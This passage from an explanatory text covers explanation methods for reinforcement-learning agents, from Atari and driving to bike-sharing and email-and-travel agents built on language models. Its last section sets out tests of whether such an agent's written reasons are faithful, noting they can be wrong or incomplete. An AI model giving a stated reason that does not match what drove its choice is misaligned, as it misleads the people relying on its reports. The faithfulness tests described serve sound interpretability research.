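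The best evidence on transfer is mixed, and it comes from studies that ran the same comparison on Atari and in another environment. VisionMask's large lead over SARFA on Ms. Pac-Man almost disappeared in highway driving. Reward bars helped people in both Pac-Man and driving, but HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Pac-Man. An Atari result can show that a method is worth trying elsewhere, but the size of the method's advantage, and even its rank among other methods, may not carry over.

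Explaining an agent's choices is easier in one respect when its input is named numbers, as in the bike-sharing task, instead of a picture. Nobody has to find a ball a few pixels wide or check whether a generator has mistakenly drawn two submarines. Much of the work on Atari explanations deals with such pixel problems, which the bike-sharing agent doesn't have.

Almost everything else is harder outside Atari. Returning to an earlier moment took extra programming even in the bike-sharing simulator, and it is impossible with a physical robot. The number of actions also grows quickly. Five possible sources, five destinations and ten quantities make 250 possible actions, compared with 18 on an Atari joystick.

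With continuous control, such as a steering angle, "another action" has no clear meaning. Turning the wheel a hundredth of a degree less is a different action, so almost any tiny change to the scene would count as a counterfactual state. COViz would have a similar problem, because the second-best angle is practically the same as the best one. Someone would first have to decide how large a difference counts, or group the control values into manoeuvres such as "brake" and "change lane".

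### When the state is text

An agent built on a language model, such as one that reads email and books travel, also chooses actions in sequence. Its state is the text it has received so far, including the results of its earlier actions, and each action is either text or a command to another program.

The same experiments are possible in principle. If the agent books a train instead of a flight, an investigator can delete a sentence from an email and run the agent again, much as she would remove a ghost. But she can't list all the alternative actions, so the user has to name one, such as the flight. Small changes are also harder to define. Counting altered words would be a poor measure of distance, because adding "not" can reverse a text's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it.

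Restoring an earlier moment is partly easier than on a console, because the text is trivial to copy. But once the agent has sent an email or bought a ticket, the investigator can't replay the decision unless the whole task runs in a simulation. If the model samples its words at random, she also needs many reruns to separate the effect of her change from chance.

The largest difference is that this agent can explain its own choices. It might write that it chose the train because the traveller dislikes flying. That explanation is another output of the network, so it needs the same tests of faithfulness as a saliency map. If deleting the traveller's remark about flying doesn't change the agent's choice but deleting an advertisement for the railway does, the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. Researchers can also plant a cue, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels,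 and check whether the agent's explanation mentions it.

If the agent writes its reasons before it acts, they become part of the text it bases its choice on, so an investigator can also test their influence by editing them. For example, the investigator can replace "the traveller dislikes flying" with "the traveller is in a hurry" and see whether the booking changes. If it doesn't, the written reason probably had little influence. If it does, the reason had some influence, though other parts of the text may have mattered just as much.
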